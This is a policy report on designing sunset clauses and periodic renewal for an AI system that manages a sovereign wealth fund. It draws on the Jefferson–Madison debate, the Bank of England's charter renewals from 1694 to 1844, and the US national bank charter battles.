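# Sunset clauses and periodic renewal of an AI fund manager's authority

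## What a sunset clause is and why an AI fund manager might have one

A sunset clause ends a law, a public body or a grant of authority on a set date unless somebody with the power to renew it does so. Legislatures have long used such clauses. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, found them in tax and bankruptcy law and in immigration and energy policy, in England as well as America. This report considers a newer case, a sunset clause on the authority of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that manages a country's sovereign wealth fund. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns and holds for its citizens' present and future needs. An AI fund manager has authority to make the fund's investment decisions within a mandate, which is the owner's written goals and limits.

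### The problem of the overseer

A government short of money may spend capital that earlier governments saved in a public fund. Even one with plenty may press the fund's manager to buy into a favoured company or region. The Hoover Institution gives the example of the Social Security Act of 1935, which envisaged a large reserve built from payroll taxes. Within four years, Congress had largely given up the plan and moved towards paying pensions out of current contributions. Vittori and Kumar (2024) warn in *Sovereign Wealth Funds* that funds without adequate transparency requirements are vulnerable to corruption.

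The usual remedy is to keep the fund's managers at a distance from the government. Canada chooses the directors of its national pension investment board through an independent process, and changing the board's governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. In Norway, the Ministry of Finance writes the mandate and the central bank, Norges Bank, makes investment decisions independently of the ministry, as Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28* describes.

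Rules that protect a fund manager from political interference also protect bad managers. A rule that stops a finance minister from interfering before an election will also stop one who has correctly noticed that the manager is failing. Human managers eventually retire or resign, which limits how long a bad one can stay. An AI system does neither, so without an end date its authority would continue until somebody managed to stop it.

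Time-limited authority is a proposed middle course. For a fixed period, the manager works within its mandate and politicians do not interfere with its decisions. Its authority then ends, and resumes only if people agree that it should.

### How close any state has come

News reports up to late November 2026 contain no example of a state handing management of a national fund to an AI system. Kazakhstan has come nearest. Its government owns a holding fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which controls the national companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists an AI system called SKAI as one of eight members, with a joining date of 26 September 2025. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI may vote on strategic, financial and governance questions. Its part in its first meeting sounds modest. It reported a 75 per cent rise in the fund's support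 for domestic producers, with purchases of 721 billion tenge over nine months, according to the prime minister's office in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). One vote in eight is far less than running a fund, as the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko also told Fergana News. He added that people will write SKAI's prompts and that the public will never learn how they framed them.

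Norway's $2.1 trillion fund, the world's largest, is moving more cautiously. About half of its 700 employees build their own AI tools, mostly to gather information, and the fund uses AI to analyse when to trade. Its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, expects AI agents to eventually make some limited decisions while people monitor them. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in April that the fund does not allow this yet because the tools still make errors. A proposal for private finance goes further. Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* returns to a 2025 argument that agents could in theory replace nearly every function of an asset management firm, including the chief executive.

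Proposals for new national funds multiplied in 2026, but most aim to capture the wealth that AI companies create. The most prominent is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June. It would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. His office values the half it would take at about $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value a year. Seven human commissioners would run it, and the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, reserves one seat for expertise in managing large funds and another for expertise in AI safety. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Ma (2026) also calls for governments to turn AI wealth into public capital. No serious public proposal for an AI-run national fund has come to light, so evidence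 on how to design a sunset clause for one has to come from other institutions whose authority expired or came up for regular review.

### Five choices that define a sunset clause

Sunset clauses can have almost nothing in common beyond an end date. Five choices determine what a particular clause does, and Texas's rules for its state agencies, as explained by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, illustrate each one.

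1. What expires. In Texas it is the agency itself. For a national fund it could be the fund, the mandate, or only the AI system's authority to invest.
2. When. A Texas agency typically gets another 12 years each time.
3. Who renews. This is the renewing body, in Texas the state legislature. It could equally be a board or the voters.
4. By what vote. Texas legislators must pass a bill through the ordinary process. A designer could ask for less, such as a simple majority in one chamber, or for more, such as two-thirds.
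5. What happens if no renewal comes in time, or the lapse outcome. An abolished Texas agency keeps its full authority for one year while it winds up its work, and its property and records then pass to another state agency.

Drafters tend to assume that renewal will happen, so they can easily neglect what follows a lapse, which may matter most for a fund. If the AI system's authority ends and nobody else may trade, the portfolio can't be adjusted as markets move. If the assets pass to a human team, or to a rule of holding the benchmark (the index the owner chooses to measure the manager against), a lapse is only an inconvenience. Legislators can also extract more by threatening a lapse when its consequences would be worse.

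Several other arrangements resemble a sunset clause but work differently. A review clause requires someone to examine a rule or power by a set date, but the rule or power continues whatever they find. American law, for instance, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and consider whether competition has made them unnecessary. If the commission fails to review a rule, the rule stays in force.

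A fixed-term appointment ends a person's tenure but not the office itself. Samruk-Kazyna's directors, for example, serve for up to three years and may be reappointed after a satisfactory performance review. When a director leaves, the government fills the seat. If an AI manager had a fixed term, that system's tenure would end, but the law would still assume that some AI system will run the fund.

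A power to dismiss the manager at any time sets no end date for its authority. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews other agencies, operates under a similar rule. It continues until the legislature passes a bill to abolish it, which can happen in any session. In practice, a sunset clause requires the manager's supporters to assemble the votes to keep it, whereas a power to dismiss requires its opponents to assemble the votes to remove it.

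### Jefferson's case for expiry and Madison's reply

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison exchanged views on whether that difference matters. Jefferson wrote from France on 6 September 1789, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy its produce without running it down for the next holder. Jefferson reasoned that the dead have no rights over the earth, so no generation can bind its successor by debts, a constitution or ordinary laws.

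He then used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality table to work out how long a generation lasts. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, which would contain 348,417 people over the age of 21 at any moment. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the adults who could have consented to a law would be gone by then, he concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

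Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes "is not an equivalent" to having those laws expire. He said it would be equivalent only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which is not possible under any form of government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A bad law can therefore stay in force for years after it loses support. This part of the argument does not depend on the mortality table, and it is the part that applies to a fund.

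Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, and divided public acts into constitutions, laws containing commitments that a legislature cannot revoke, and ordinary laws. He argued that a constitution that expired would lose the respect that comes with age. Revising it periodically might create factions, and if they failed to agree, the country could be left without a lawful government. Public debts, his main example of an irrevocable commitment, often pay for things that benefit later generations, such as repelling an invader, so he thought it fair for those generations to help pay.

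Madison's objections to letting ordinary laws expire were practical. Most property rights rest on such laws, and if the laws lapsed, there would be violent struggles between "those interested in reviving and those interested in new-modelling" the old arrangement. Property would lose value as the date drew near, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewd. Jefferson's best point was that obstacles make it hard to pass a repeal. Madison replied that the same obstacles make it just as hard to pass a renewal, so good laws would expire along with the bad. He preferred to rely on tacit assent, under which the public may be taken to agree where nobody has positively objected.

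Madison accepted end dates in particular cases. He granted in the letter that the principle has its uses, and in the First Congress he had successfully proposed a sunset clause for the Impost Act, a revenue law. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry argued in that debate that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

A sunset clause can make a manager much more likely to lose its authority, even if opinions of the manager stay the same. A veto-holder is a person, party or chamber that can block a decision by refusing. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep the manager. If authority is permanent and all three must agree to remove the manager, the probability that it loses its authority is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If authority expires and all three must agree to renew it, the probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per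 cent. The difference comes from the 48 per cent of cases where the three disagree, because the manager then stays if its authority is permanent and goes if it expires. Real veto-holders share parties and read the same newspapers, so they would disagree less often, and they would also bargain, which this calculation leaves out.

### Which objections bear on a fund

Madison's worry about property is much weaker here, because the state owns the fund's shares and bonds both before and after the deadline, and only one manager's authority lapses. A listed share doesn't lose value because its owner is reconsidering who manages it. But a partner who builds a port with the fund over 15 years has to trust that the contract will outlast the manager that signed it, which is a smaller version of Madison's point about irrevocable commitments. Such long private contracts should bind the fund, whoever manages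 it. Even then, a manager near the end of its term may have reason to avoid investments that look poor for years before they pay.

An AI fund manager can also face an interregnum, and how serious that is depends on what happens when its authority lapses. Shrewd traders have an advantage here too, because if they can predict a renewal vote, they can trade ahead of whatever a very large fund will have to buy or sell afterwards.

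The struggle over new-modelling is the objection that should trouble a designer most. A vote on whether to keep the manager is hard to separate from a vote on what the manager is for. People who want a bigger dividend, more investment at home or no investment in arms makers will know the date years ahead. Jefferson's answer, a fair one, is that such groups press their claims anyway, and less visibly when there is no date. Neither man could settle the point by argument, because it depends on what legislators do when a deadline arrives.

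### Two rival predictions

The correction prediction is that scheduled renewal concentrates interference at known dates. The manager works undisturbed between those dates, and at each one the public examines its record closely and changes what has gone wrong. Alexander Hamilton relied on this reasoning in Federalist 26, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, which limits each grant of army funding to two years. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the funding and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would warn the public if the majority overreached. Gersen finds the assumption behind this reasoning plausible but far from proven.

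The bargaining prediction starts from the same renewal dates. At each one, any party that can block renewal can demand something in return for agreeing to it, such as a railway, a ministry or a higher payout. The demand need not have anything to do with how well the manager has invested. On this view, a good manager gives blockers more leverage than a bad one, because the others will concede more to keep it.

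Both predictions imply a burst of activity around the deadline, so activity alone is not evidence for either. The content of the changes distinguishes them. Correction should produce new terms that address faults in the manager's record, with little activity between deadlines. Bargaining should produce concessions unrelated to that record, along with late decisions and short extensions that maintain the threat of expiry. Renewal may also be a formality, in which case both predictions fail.

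### An invented fund

This report uses an invented fund to make it easier to apply lessons from one institution to another. The fund is worth 10,000 billion in local currency, so one percentage point of return is 100 billion. The state always owns the assets, and the fund pays citizens a dividend. An AI system manages it under a mandate that people write, and the system's authority expires every five years unless they renew it.

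The dividend gives every household a reason to care about the renewal vote and every candidate something to promise. Alaska has paid one since 1982 from its oil fund, which also helps finance the state budget. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 a person in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). For the invented fund, this section leaves open who renews the manager's authority, what vote is required and what happens if the authority lapses, because the historical cases differ most on these choices.

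## The Bank of England's charter renewals, 1694 to 1844

The Bank of England began as a private company with a temporary charter. For its first 150 years it bargained with Parliament over how long it could keep its privileges, and it usually paid for extensions. It is an imperfect model for a fund manager because it lent to the state rather than managing the state's savings, and its profits went to shareholders. But it offers a long record of an institution doing important public work while its guaranteed term kept running out.

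### The bargain of 1694

England was at war with France in 1694, and taxes did not cover the cost. Parliament invited the public to lend the government £1.2 million. It promised the lenders £100,000 a year from duties on shipping and drink, and let them form a company that could take deposits, issue notes and make loans. *Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman, 2003) breaks the annual payment down into 8 per cent interest and a £4,000 management fee. The company could never demand its money back, though its shareholders could sell their shares.

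*An Act for granting to theire Majesties severall Rates and Duties*, reproduced by British History Online, allowed Parliament to close the Bank at any time after 1 August 1705 if it gave twelve months' notice and repaid the £1.2 million with any arrears.

This was an option to terminate rather than a sunset clause, so the Bank continued if nobody acted. To close it, its opponents had to win a vote and find a sum equal to twelve years of payments. Renewal therefore did less than it does under a sunset clause, since it only postponed the earliest date on which Parliament could give notice. After that date the Bank would stay open, but Parliament could close it with a year's notice.

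The Bank had to trust Parliament even during the guaranteed years. Broz and Grossman point out that no constitutional rule stopped Parliament from passing a law to abolish the Bank early. The main deterrent was that a government that broke its word to one set of lenders could expect to pay later lenders more.

### What each side got

The first renewal came after only three years, in 1697. Parliament had authorised a rival, the Land Bank, which never opened because its promoters could not raise the loan they had promised the government. The Bank of England wanted protection from any further rivals. It took in just over £1 million of new capital, four-fifths of it in tallies, which were government IOUs then selling at a 40 per cent discount. In return, Parliament promised to allow no other bank for as long as the Bank of England lasted.

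That promise did not stop private partnerships from opening banks. In 1708, the Bank made an interest-free loan of £400,000 in exchange for a ban on banking in England by any association of more than six people. Banks at the time raised most of their money by issuing notes, and six partners could supply only limited capital, so no rival note issuer could grow to near the Bank's size.

The next five renewals kept the monopoly in place, and the Bank supplied some financial service or payment each time. In 1742 it lent the government £1.6 million without interest. The government already owed it £1.6 million at 6 per cent, so the same yearly interest now covered twice the debt. In 1764 the Bank lent £1 million for two years at 3 per cent and also gave the state £110,000. *The Bank of England's profits across 300 years* (Anson and Capie, 2022) reports that a clerk entered the gift in the Bank's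 ledger as money given for the renewal of the charter.

In 1781 members of Parliament debated the price of renewing the Bank's charter. The prime minister, Lord North, wanted to borrow £2 million from the Bank at 3 per cent to pay off navy debt from the American war, and offered to extend its privileges from 1786 to 1812. He estimated the public's gain at £300,000 to £500,000. George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, replied that the public "had an estate to sell" and that the House should ask what the estate was worth before discussing how to spend the proceeds. He reckoned that ministers were selling several millions in monopoly profits for £150,000. (The loan ran for three years, so a rate 2.5 percentage points below the market's would have saved £150,000.) Savile also objected to the timing, because the old charter had five years to run and the government could expect better terms after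 the war. The House passed the renewal by 109 votes to 30.

Neither man could check his figure. The Bank told its shareholders nothing about its profits beyond the dividend, and Anson and Capie find little evidence that anyone negotiating a renewal knew the true amount. Members of Parliament estimated profits from dividends and share prices. William Ewer, the Bank's governor and a member of the Commons, argued that some of the profit came from the directors' efforts and not from the charter, which made the charter's value even harder to establish.

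### Renewals that came early

The Bank and the government often agreed renewals long before the dates set in the charters. The table draws on Broz and Grossman's record of the renewals and their list of war years.

| Renewal | Guaranteed years left | New earliest end date | At war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | 8 | 1710 | Yes |
| 1708 | 1 | 1732 | Yes |
| 1713 | 19 | 1742 | Yes |
| 1742 | 0 | 1764 | Yes |
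| 1764 | 0 | 1786 | No |
| 1781 | 5 | 1812 | Yes |
| 1800 | 12 | 1833 | Yes |
| 1833 | 0 | 1855 | No |
| 1844 | 11, or 0 counting a break date | 1855 | No |

(The 1708 law passed early in 1709 by the modern calendar, which is why only one year was left.)

Four of the nine renewals came at least five years early on these figures, which wrongly count the 1844 renewal as a fifth. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister Sir Robert Peel told the Commons in February 1843 that the government could give notice of changes to the charter from 1 August 1844. The 1833 charter therefore had a break clause after ten years, and the 1844 renewal came on time.

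In each of the other four early renewals, a Parliament that needed money took away a later Parliament's chance to reconsider the charter. Because Parliament extended the charter in 1713, the Bank was in no danger of losing it in 1732. The renewals of 1781 and 1800 likewise removed the decisions due in 1786 and 1812.

Bargaining also took place outside the formal renewals. vLex's *Bank of England Act 1708* recites an earlier law on house duties that kept the Bank in existence until the government had redeemed certain Exchequer bills, a form of short-term public debt. That extension is not among the nine renewals. In May 1822, eleven years before the charter could end, members of the Commons debated reports that another renewal was being negotiated, though one member had heard that the talks were over.

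Contrary to the correction prediction, the expiry dates in the Bank's charter did not confine interference, because Parliament could renew the charter early whenever it wanted money. The hypothetical fund would have the same weakness. If the AI system's authority ran to the end of year five, a government short of cash in year two could offer the company that supplies the system another ten years for an immediate payment, and voters in year five would find the decision already made. A rule allowing renewal only in the final year of a term would help, although a later legislature could repeal it.

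### Deficits, share prices and the timing of renewal

Broz and Grossman used 151 years of data to test what drove the timing of renewals. They studied the hazard, which is the probability that Parliament would replace a charter in a given year if the charter had lasted until then. Their Cox model estimates how far a condition such as a budget deficit multiplies the hazard. It compares charters of the same age, so it needs no assumption about how the hazard changes as a charter ages. For example, Parliament replaced the 1764 charter after 17 years, so the model compares the deficit in 1781 with those in 1730, 1759, 1798 and 1817, when four other charters reached that age without being replaced. If deficits tend to be larger in the renewal years than in the comparison years, the estimated effect of deficits on renewal is positive.

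Broz and Grossman measure the budget balance as revenue minus spending, divided by revenue plus spending. Each extra percentage point of surplus multiplied the hazard of a new charter by 0.934, a fall of 6.6 per cent. They report that each extra point of deficit raised the chance of a new charter by 6.6 per cent, though strictly the rise is about 7.1 per cent (1/0.934 ≈ 1.071). If deficits made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about once in a hundred times (P = .010).

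The same slip causes a larger error in the paper's wartime example. On this measure the deficit averaged 16.8 per cent in the 70 years of war and 6.6 per cent over the whole period, a gap of 10.2 points. Broz and Grossman raise 0.934 to the power of 10.236, get 0.497, and conclude that wartime deficits made renewal 50 per cent more likely. But 0.497 is the hazard at the average deficit divided by the hazard at the wartime deficit, so renewal was about twice as likely at the wartime deficit (1/0.497 = 2.01). The correction helps their argument, as does a simple count of renewals. Six fell in the 70 years of war and three in the 81 years of peace, so the yearly rate was about 2.3 times as high in wartime.

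Share prices also predicted renewal. Among years with similar deficits, a 1 per cent rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year was associated with a 13 per cent higher chance of a new charter. Broz and Grossman infer that ministers saw the monopoly becoming more valuable and sought more of that value. That is plausible, since members quoted share prices in debate. But the expected renewal may instead have caused the rise, if investors heard it was coming and bid up the shares.

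The Bank's share price also tended to rise after a renewal, which suggests that shareholders thought the new charter was worth more than it had cost them. This evidence is weak because the pattern was not dramatic and progress in a war could also have raised the price.

Nine renewals are very few for a model of this kind. The charter of 1800 lasted 33 years, longer than any other, so there was no charter of the same age to compare it with when Parliament replaced it. With so few cases, the size of the estimates is unstable. When Broz and Grossman include the change in share price over two years, the estimated fall in the hazard of renewal for each point of surplus goes from 6.6 per cent to about 24 per cent. Larger deficits make renewal more likely in every version of the model, and that direction is more trustworthy than any estimate of the size. Broz and Grossman also report that deficits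 grew more sharply before renewals that came over ten years early, but that group contains only 1713, 1800 and 1844, and 1844 should not be in it.

A study of when the charter was renewed cannot show whether the public got a fair price. Broz and Grossman did not estimate the value of the loans, fees and privileges in each charter because the contracts were too complicated. They also assumed that the charter did not affect government spending, although ministers who expected a loan from the Bank might have spent more beforehand.

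### A sale of privilege or a revised contract

Critics at the time thought Parliament sold a monopoly whenever war emptied the Treasury, and did so cheaply because it was desperate. According to Hansard, the economist David Ricardo said in the 1822 debate that every farthing the Bank made "ought to belong to the public". He blamed ministers for the bargains and did not blame the directors for profiting from them. Another member, Monck, compared the government and the Bank to a spendthrift and a usurer.

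Broz and Grossman see the charters as incomplete contracts, which do not specify what each side must do in every future situation because nobody can foresee them all. In 1694 nobody knew when the next war would come, how much the Bank would earn or which competitors would appear. A permanent charter would have fixed the terms without this knowledge. Renewal let the government ask for more when its needs or the Bank's profits grew, and let the Bank respond to threats such as the Land Bank. The possibility of closure may also have restrained the Bank between renewals. Anson and Capie judge that the Bank had limited scope to exploit its position because it feared losing its privileges.

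The state also got good value in return for the charter. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, argue that the Bank supplied ready cash while taxes and loans were still coming in. Without it, the army and navy would have had to wait for their money. This weakens the comparison with a politician who demands a railway in return for renewing a fund manager's authority, because lending to the government was the Bank's job and the cheap loan in 1781 was part of it.

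Still, a renewal that suited both the government and the Bank could harm people who had no part in the negotiation. For more than a century, the six-person rule kept provincial banks small and fragile, and contemporaries partly blamed their weakness for the banking crisis of 1825. Parliament relaxed the rule in 1826 by ordinary legislation, seven years before the charter could end. Five renewals had failed to correct it, which is unsurprising because the rule was much of what the Bank was paying for. On this point the critics have the stronger argument, because although renewal did revise the incomplete contracts, it revised them to suit the government and the Bank.

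The loans also made the Bank harder to close. To end the charter, Parliament had to repay what the government owed, and permanent loans such as the one in 1742 increased this debt. It grew from £1.2 million in 1694 to about £14.5 million by 1833. A concession that secured one renewal could therefore make the next harder to refuse. Parliament never refused, whereas American politicians twice declined to renew a national bank's charter.

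### The renewals of 1833 and 1844

The last two renewals look more like correction. By then the government could borrow from the wider bond market, and Broz and Grossman accept that their explanation fits less well after 1800. Goulburn's *A copy of the correspondence between the Chancellor of the Exchequer* prints the letters that the government and the Bank exchanged in April 1833. The chancellor, Lord Althorp, offered a ten-year charter. He wanted the Bank to publish weekly accounts three months in arrears, share its profits above a set level, and manage the public debt for free. The state had been paying £248,000 a year for that service.

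The directors asked for 21 years, calling frequent interference with the monetary system "an evil of no ordinary magnitude". They warned that publishing the accounts could worsen a panic like that of 1825. But they told the chancellor that the Bank made about £1.17 million a year, the kind of figure that Savile and North had had to guess. The final charter combined both sides' terms, running for 21 years with the break after ten.

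Peel used that break to change how the Bank worked. In his speech of 6 May 1844, he proposed separating the issue of notes from ordinary banking and limiting notes without bullion behind them to £14 million. Every bank that issued notes would have to publish the amount weekly. He presented the plan as a remedy for sudden swings in the quantity of money, reckless speculation by joint-stock banks, and failures that had ruined their creditors. These terms meet the test for correction because they addressed faults in the existing system, whether or not the remedy was right.

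The Bank still strongly influenced its own reform. Notes published by The Peel Web describe a memorandum from the governor and deputy governor to Peel that outlined the whole 1844 Act. Eleven years earlier, in Hansard's *The Renewal of the Bank Charter*, a member named Gisborne complained that most of the evidence for renewal was one-sided and that many of the witnesses were Bank directors or bill-brokers. Overseers who depend on the manager for information will find it hard to avoid such influence, and an AI fund manager could make them even more dependent.

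The government urgently needed the Bank's money in 1781 but not in 1844. Economists had also learned more about banking by then, so we can't tell from two renewals how much the change in public finances mattered. The contrast is still a warning for the invented fund, because its 10,000 billion would tempt any government with a large deficit. If the renewal date fell in a bad budget year, ministers might care more about getting a bigger payout than about the manager's record.

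The *Bank Charter Act 1844* kept an option to end the Bank's exclusive privileges. After 1 August 1855, the House of Commons alone could give the Bank twelve months' notice by resolution, but the privileges would end only once Parliament had repaid about £11 million. The Bank continued past that date, and Parliament never passed another renewal. The state nationalised the Bank in 1946 through an ordinary law that was not prompted by a charter date.

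## The Banks of the United States and the Federal Reserve's twenty-year charter

Congress gave twenty-year charters to three successive central banks. It refused to renew the first in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the second in 1832. In 1927, Congress made the third charter, the Federal Reserve's, permanent seven years before it was due to expire. Unlike the Bank of England's charter, all three American charters began with true sunset clauses.

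### The First Bank and the votes of 1811

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, based his plan for a national bank on the Bank of England's charter, according to Hill's *The First Bank of the United States*. The First Bank opened in 1791 with $10 million in capital, a fifth of it owned by the government. It held the government's money, paid its bills, and lent to it and to private businesses. It also restrained state-chartered banks, which issued their own notes. When the First Bank received those notes, it could demand gold or silver for them, and a state bank that was short of metal then had to lend less.

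Thomas Jefferson argued in 1791 that the Constitution gave the federal government no authority to create a bank, and he feared that the proposed bank would favour merchants over farmers. The House of Representatives approved the bank by 39 votes to 20, according to Econlib's *Bank Controversies*.

The shareholders asked for a renewal in 1808, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended it the following year. Congress did not debate the request properly until January 1811, weeks before the charter ended. The House rejected renewal by one vote. The Senate split 17 to 17, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and Vice-President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against it. The Bank closed on 3 March.

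Many opponents repeated the constitutional objections of 1791. *The Bank War* (Wells, 2023) adds that the Bank seemed less necessary once the government had repaid most of its Revolutionary War debts. Some members resented the British investors who owned shares, though foreigners could not vote them. State banks had multiplied since 1791, and they lobbied against an institution that could discipline them. *The Balance of Power* (Todd, 2012) explains that they also wanted to hold the government's deposits themselves.

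Few people seem to have thought the Bank had done its job badly. James Madison, who had opposed its creation and was now president, favoured renewal because it had worked well, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Hamilton's Federalist party had lost power to Madison's party, which hurt the Bank, and Madison and Gallatin could not persuade enough of their own party to support renewal. Renewal failed by one vote in each chamber, so principle, party and the state banks' self-interest could each have been decisive.

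The expiry rule was probably decisive as well. If the charter had been permanent and the same politicians had split the same way on a bill to abolish the Bank, the bill would have passed the House by one vote and the Senate by Clinton's tie-breaking vote. Madison could then have vetoed it, and the Bank's opponents were far short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

The United States went to war with Britain the next year, having given up its main source of loans. State banks issued more and more notes to pay for the war until, in 1814, they could no longer exchange them for gold and silver. In April 1814, Madison reluctantly accepted that the country needed another national bank. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* describes how Madison dropped the idea when peace seemed near and returned to it when the government's finances worsened. He signed the new charter in April 1816,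 five years after the old one lapsed.

Chance probably contributed to the defeat of the First Bank of the United States in 1811. One more vote in each chamber would have saved it. Most of the Bank of England's renewals came in wartime, when the government needed money, but Congress voted in peacetime, with the debt falling. If the charter had expired two years later, the government would have been deciding whether to close its own lender during a war.

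### Biddle's early application

The Second Bank's first president lent recklessly and nearly bankrupted it within three years. Nicholas Biddle, a Philadelphia financier who took over in 1823, managed it far better. By the end of the 1820s, the Bank was making about a fifth of all loans to American businesses and farmers. *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States* (Hammond, 1947) quotes Gallatin's 1831 judgement that the Bank had "effectually checked excessive issues" of notes by the state banks.

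Jackson nevertheless told Congress in 1829 that the Bank had failed to provide a sound currency. Hammond calls this plainly untrue in the usual sense of the words, but explains that Jackson counted only gold and silver coin as sound money. By that standard, the Bank could not succeed, however well Biddle ran it, because it issued paper notes. The invented fund could face the same problem if a party that wanted it to build houses at home judged a manager whose mandate was to earn returns abroad.

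Biddle responded to Jackson's message with a national publicity campaign. Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* reports estimates that the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing between early 1830 and July 1832. It also lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to members of Congress. The Bank's defenders argued that editors and congressmen who offered good security had as much right to borrow as anyone else. That may be true of each loan, but many borrowers were about to vote on the Bank's charter or write about it.

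The charter ran until March 1836, so Biddle could have waited to apply for renewal. Jackson had sent mixed signals, and in 1831 he gave two important cabinet posts to supporters of the Bank. But Senator Henry Clay, who was to run against Jackson in 1832, urged Biddle to apply before the election, when a veto might cost Jackson votes. A re-elected president would have little to lose, and Biddle thought Jackson would be "ten times more disposed" to refuse after the election. The University of Texas' *The Celebrated Bank War* points out that Clay and his allies also wanted an election issue.

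Biddle applied for renewal in January 1832. Congress passed a bill that summer extending the charter for fifteen years from 1836, and by Wells's count it included seven of the ten reforms Jackson had requested. The House vote was 107 to 85, according to American Heritage's *Old Hickory vs Nicholas Biddle and Second Bank*. The majority was 21 votes short of the 128 needed to override a veto if the same members voted.

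### Jackson's reasons for the veto

Jackson vetoed the bill within a week of receiving it. Like George Savile in the British debate of 1781, he complained about the price. In his message of July 10, 1832, Jackson valued the Bank's monopoly at $17 million and objected that Congress was selling it for $3 million. Private investors held Bank stock with a face value of $28 million, which Jackson thought would sell for $42 million even with the new fee. He added the $3 million fee to this $14 million gain to reach $17 million.

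The Bank would pay that fee at $200,000 a year for fifteen years. At 6 per cent interest, the payments were worth only about $1.9 million as a lump sum when they began, which made the sale look even cheaper. But Jackson attributed the whole premium on the shares to the charter, including any part that came from good management. Elsewhere in the message he put the shareholders' gain from renewal at $7 million or more. A rival group of citizens had also offered to take a charter on terms more favourable to the government. Congress had turned them down, but their offer was better evidence of the charter's value than either side's calculations.

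Jackson also feared the Bank's political power, especially at renewal. He wrote that if Congress regularly renewed the charter on the Bank's terms, the Bank's directors might seldom interfere in public affairs, but anyone who tried to prevent a renewal "would be made to feel its influence". On his account, the deadline gives a powerful institution its best reason to use its power, which reverses the usual argument for a sunset clause.

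The Bank's supporters had warned that closing it would cause distress as it called in its loans. Jackson replied that four years was ample time, and that a well-managed bank could close without much disruption. He then asked whether the supporters' argument would ever be weaker. If the pain of closing an institution is enough reason to renew it, the institution is effectively permanent. His reply is strong, but it depends on the institution having a workable way to close.

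Jackson's constitutional objection also concerned time. The 1816 charter promised that Congress would create no rival national bank for twenty years, and the new bill extended the promise. Jackson argued, in language close to Jefferson's, that members of Congress "may not limit the discretion of their successors". The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank in 1819, but he denied that its opinion bound a president deciding whether to sign a bill. He said he had no doubt that someone could design a lawful national bank, so his principles did not require him to end national banking.

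Biddle thought the message so damaging to Jackson that he had 30,000 copies printed. Jackson won the election by 219 electoral votes to 49 and took the result as public approval of the veto. Voters weigh many issues in a presidential election, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about one charter.

The Bank's charter was not renewed mainly because of party conflict, Jackson's convictions and the state banks, rather than the Bank's performance. *The "Monster" of Chestnut Street* (Davies, 2008) notes that many legislators thought the Bank had managed the nation's money wisely. The number of state banks had grown from 31 in 1801 to 329 in 1829, and Hammond doubts that Jackson's supporters could have destroyed the Bank without them. Biddle's timing turned the charter into an election issue, but waiting would probably not have saved it, because Jackson's second term ran until March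 1837, a year past the expiry date.

### The deposits and the contraction of credit

The veto left the Bank with almost four years of its charter, but Jackson did not wait for it to expire. The charter required the government to keep its money in the Bank unless the Treasury secretary ordered otherwise. Jackson replaced two secretaries who would not give that order and then appointed Roger Taney, who did. From October 1833, the government deposited new revenue in selected state banks and gradually spent its balance at the Bank, which fell from $7.5 million in November to about $2 million in March, according to Wells. Taney owned shares in the Union Bank of Baltimore, one of the first state banks to receive the deposits.

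The Bank's fixed term gave it little protection because a separate power let the government take away most of its public role. A guaranteed five-year term would likewise give the hypothetical fund's manager little protection if a finance minister could withdraw the fund's money at will.

Biddle began to cut credit before the deposits left, in steps that Esbitt (1970) describes in *International Capital Flows and Domestic Economic Fluctuation*. In August 1833, amid rumours of the removal, the Bank capped its lending and stopped buying bills of exchange (traders' promises of payment) with more than ninety days to run. The directors ordered a reduction of $5.8 million in loans on 8 October and a further $3.3 million on 23 January 1834. By July, lending had fallen by $13.2 million, or about 21 per cent. Interest rates on short-term business loans in New York and Boston rose from between 5.5 and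 7 per cent to 24 per cent by the end of January.

The slump that followed was short and fairly mild. Esbitt attributes this partly to luck, as $15.8 million of gold and silver flowed into the country that financial year, up from $4.4 million the year before. Banks in New York City and Massachusetts also lent more while Biddle lent less.

### What Biddle wanted

Historians disagree about how far Biddle meant the contraction to pressure the government. Hill writes that Biddle thought it might turn the public against Jackson, bring back the deposits and perhaps win a new charter. In February 1834 Biddle wrote that the Bank felt "no vocation" to repair the harm that Jackson's men had done if Congress failed to act. Campbell sees both caution and vindictiveness in the contraction, and finds some evidence that Biddle wanted hardship to convince Americans that they needed a national bank. Hammond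 accepts that there was resentment in the Bank's policy but points out that a bank about to lose its charter has to call in loans, whatever its president intends.

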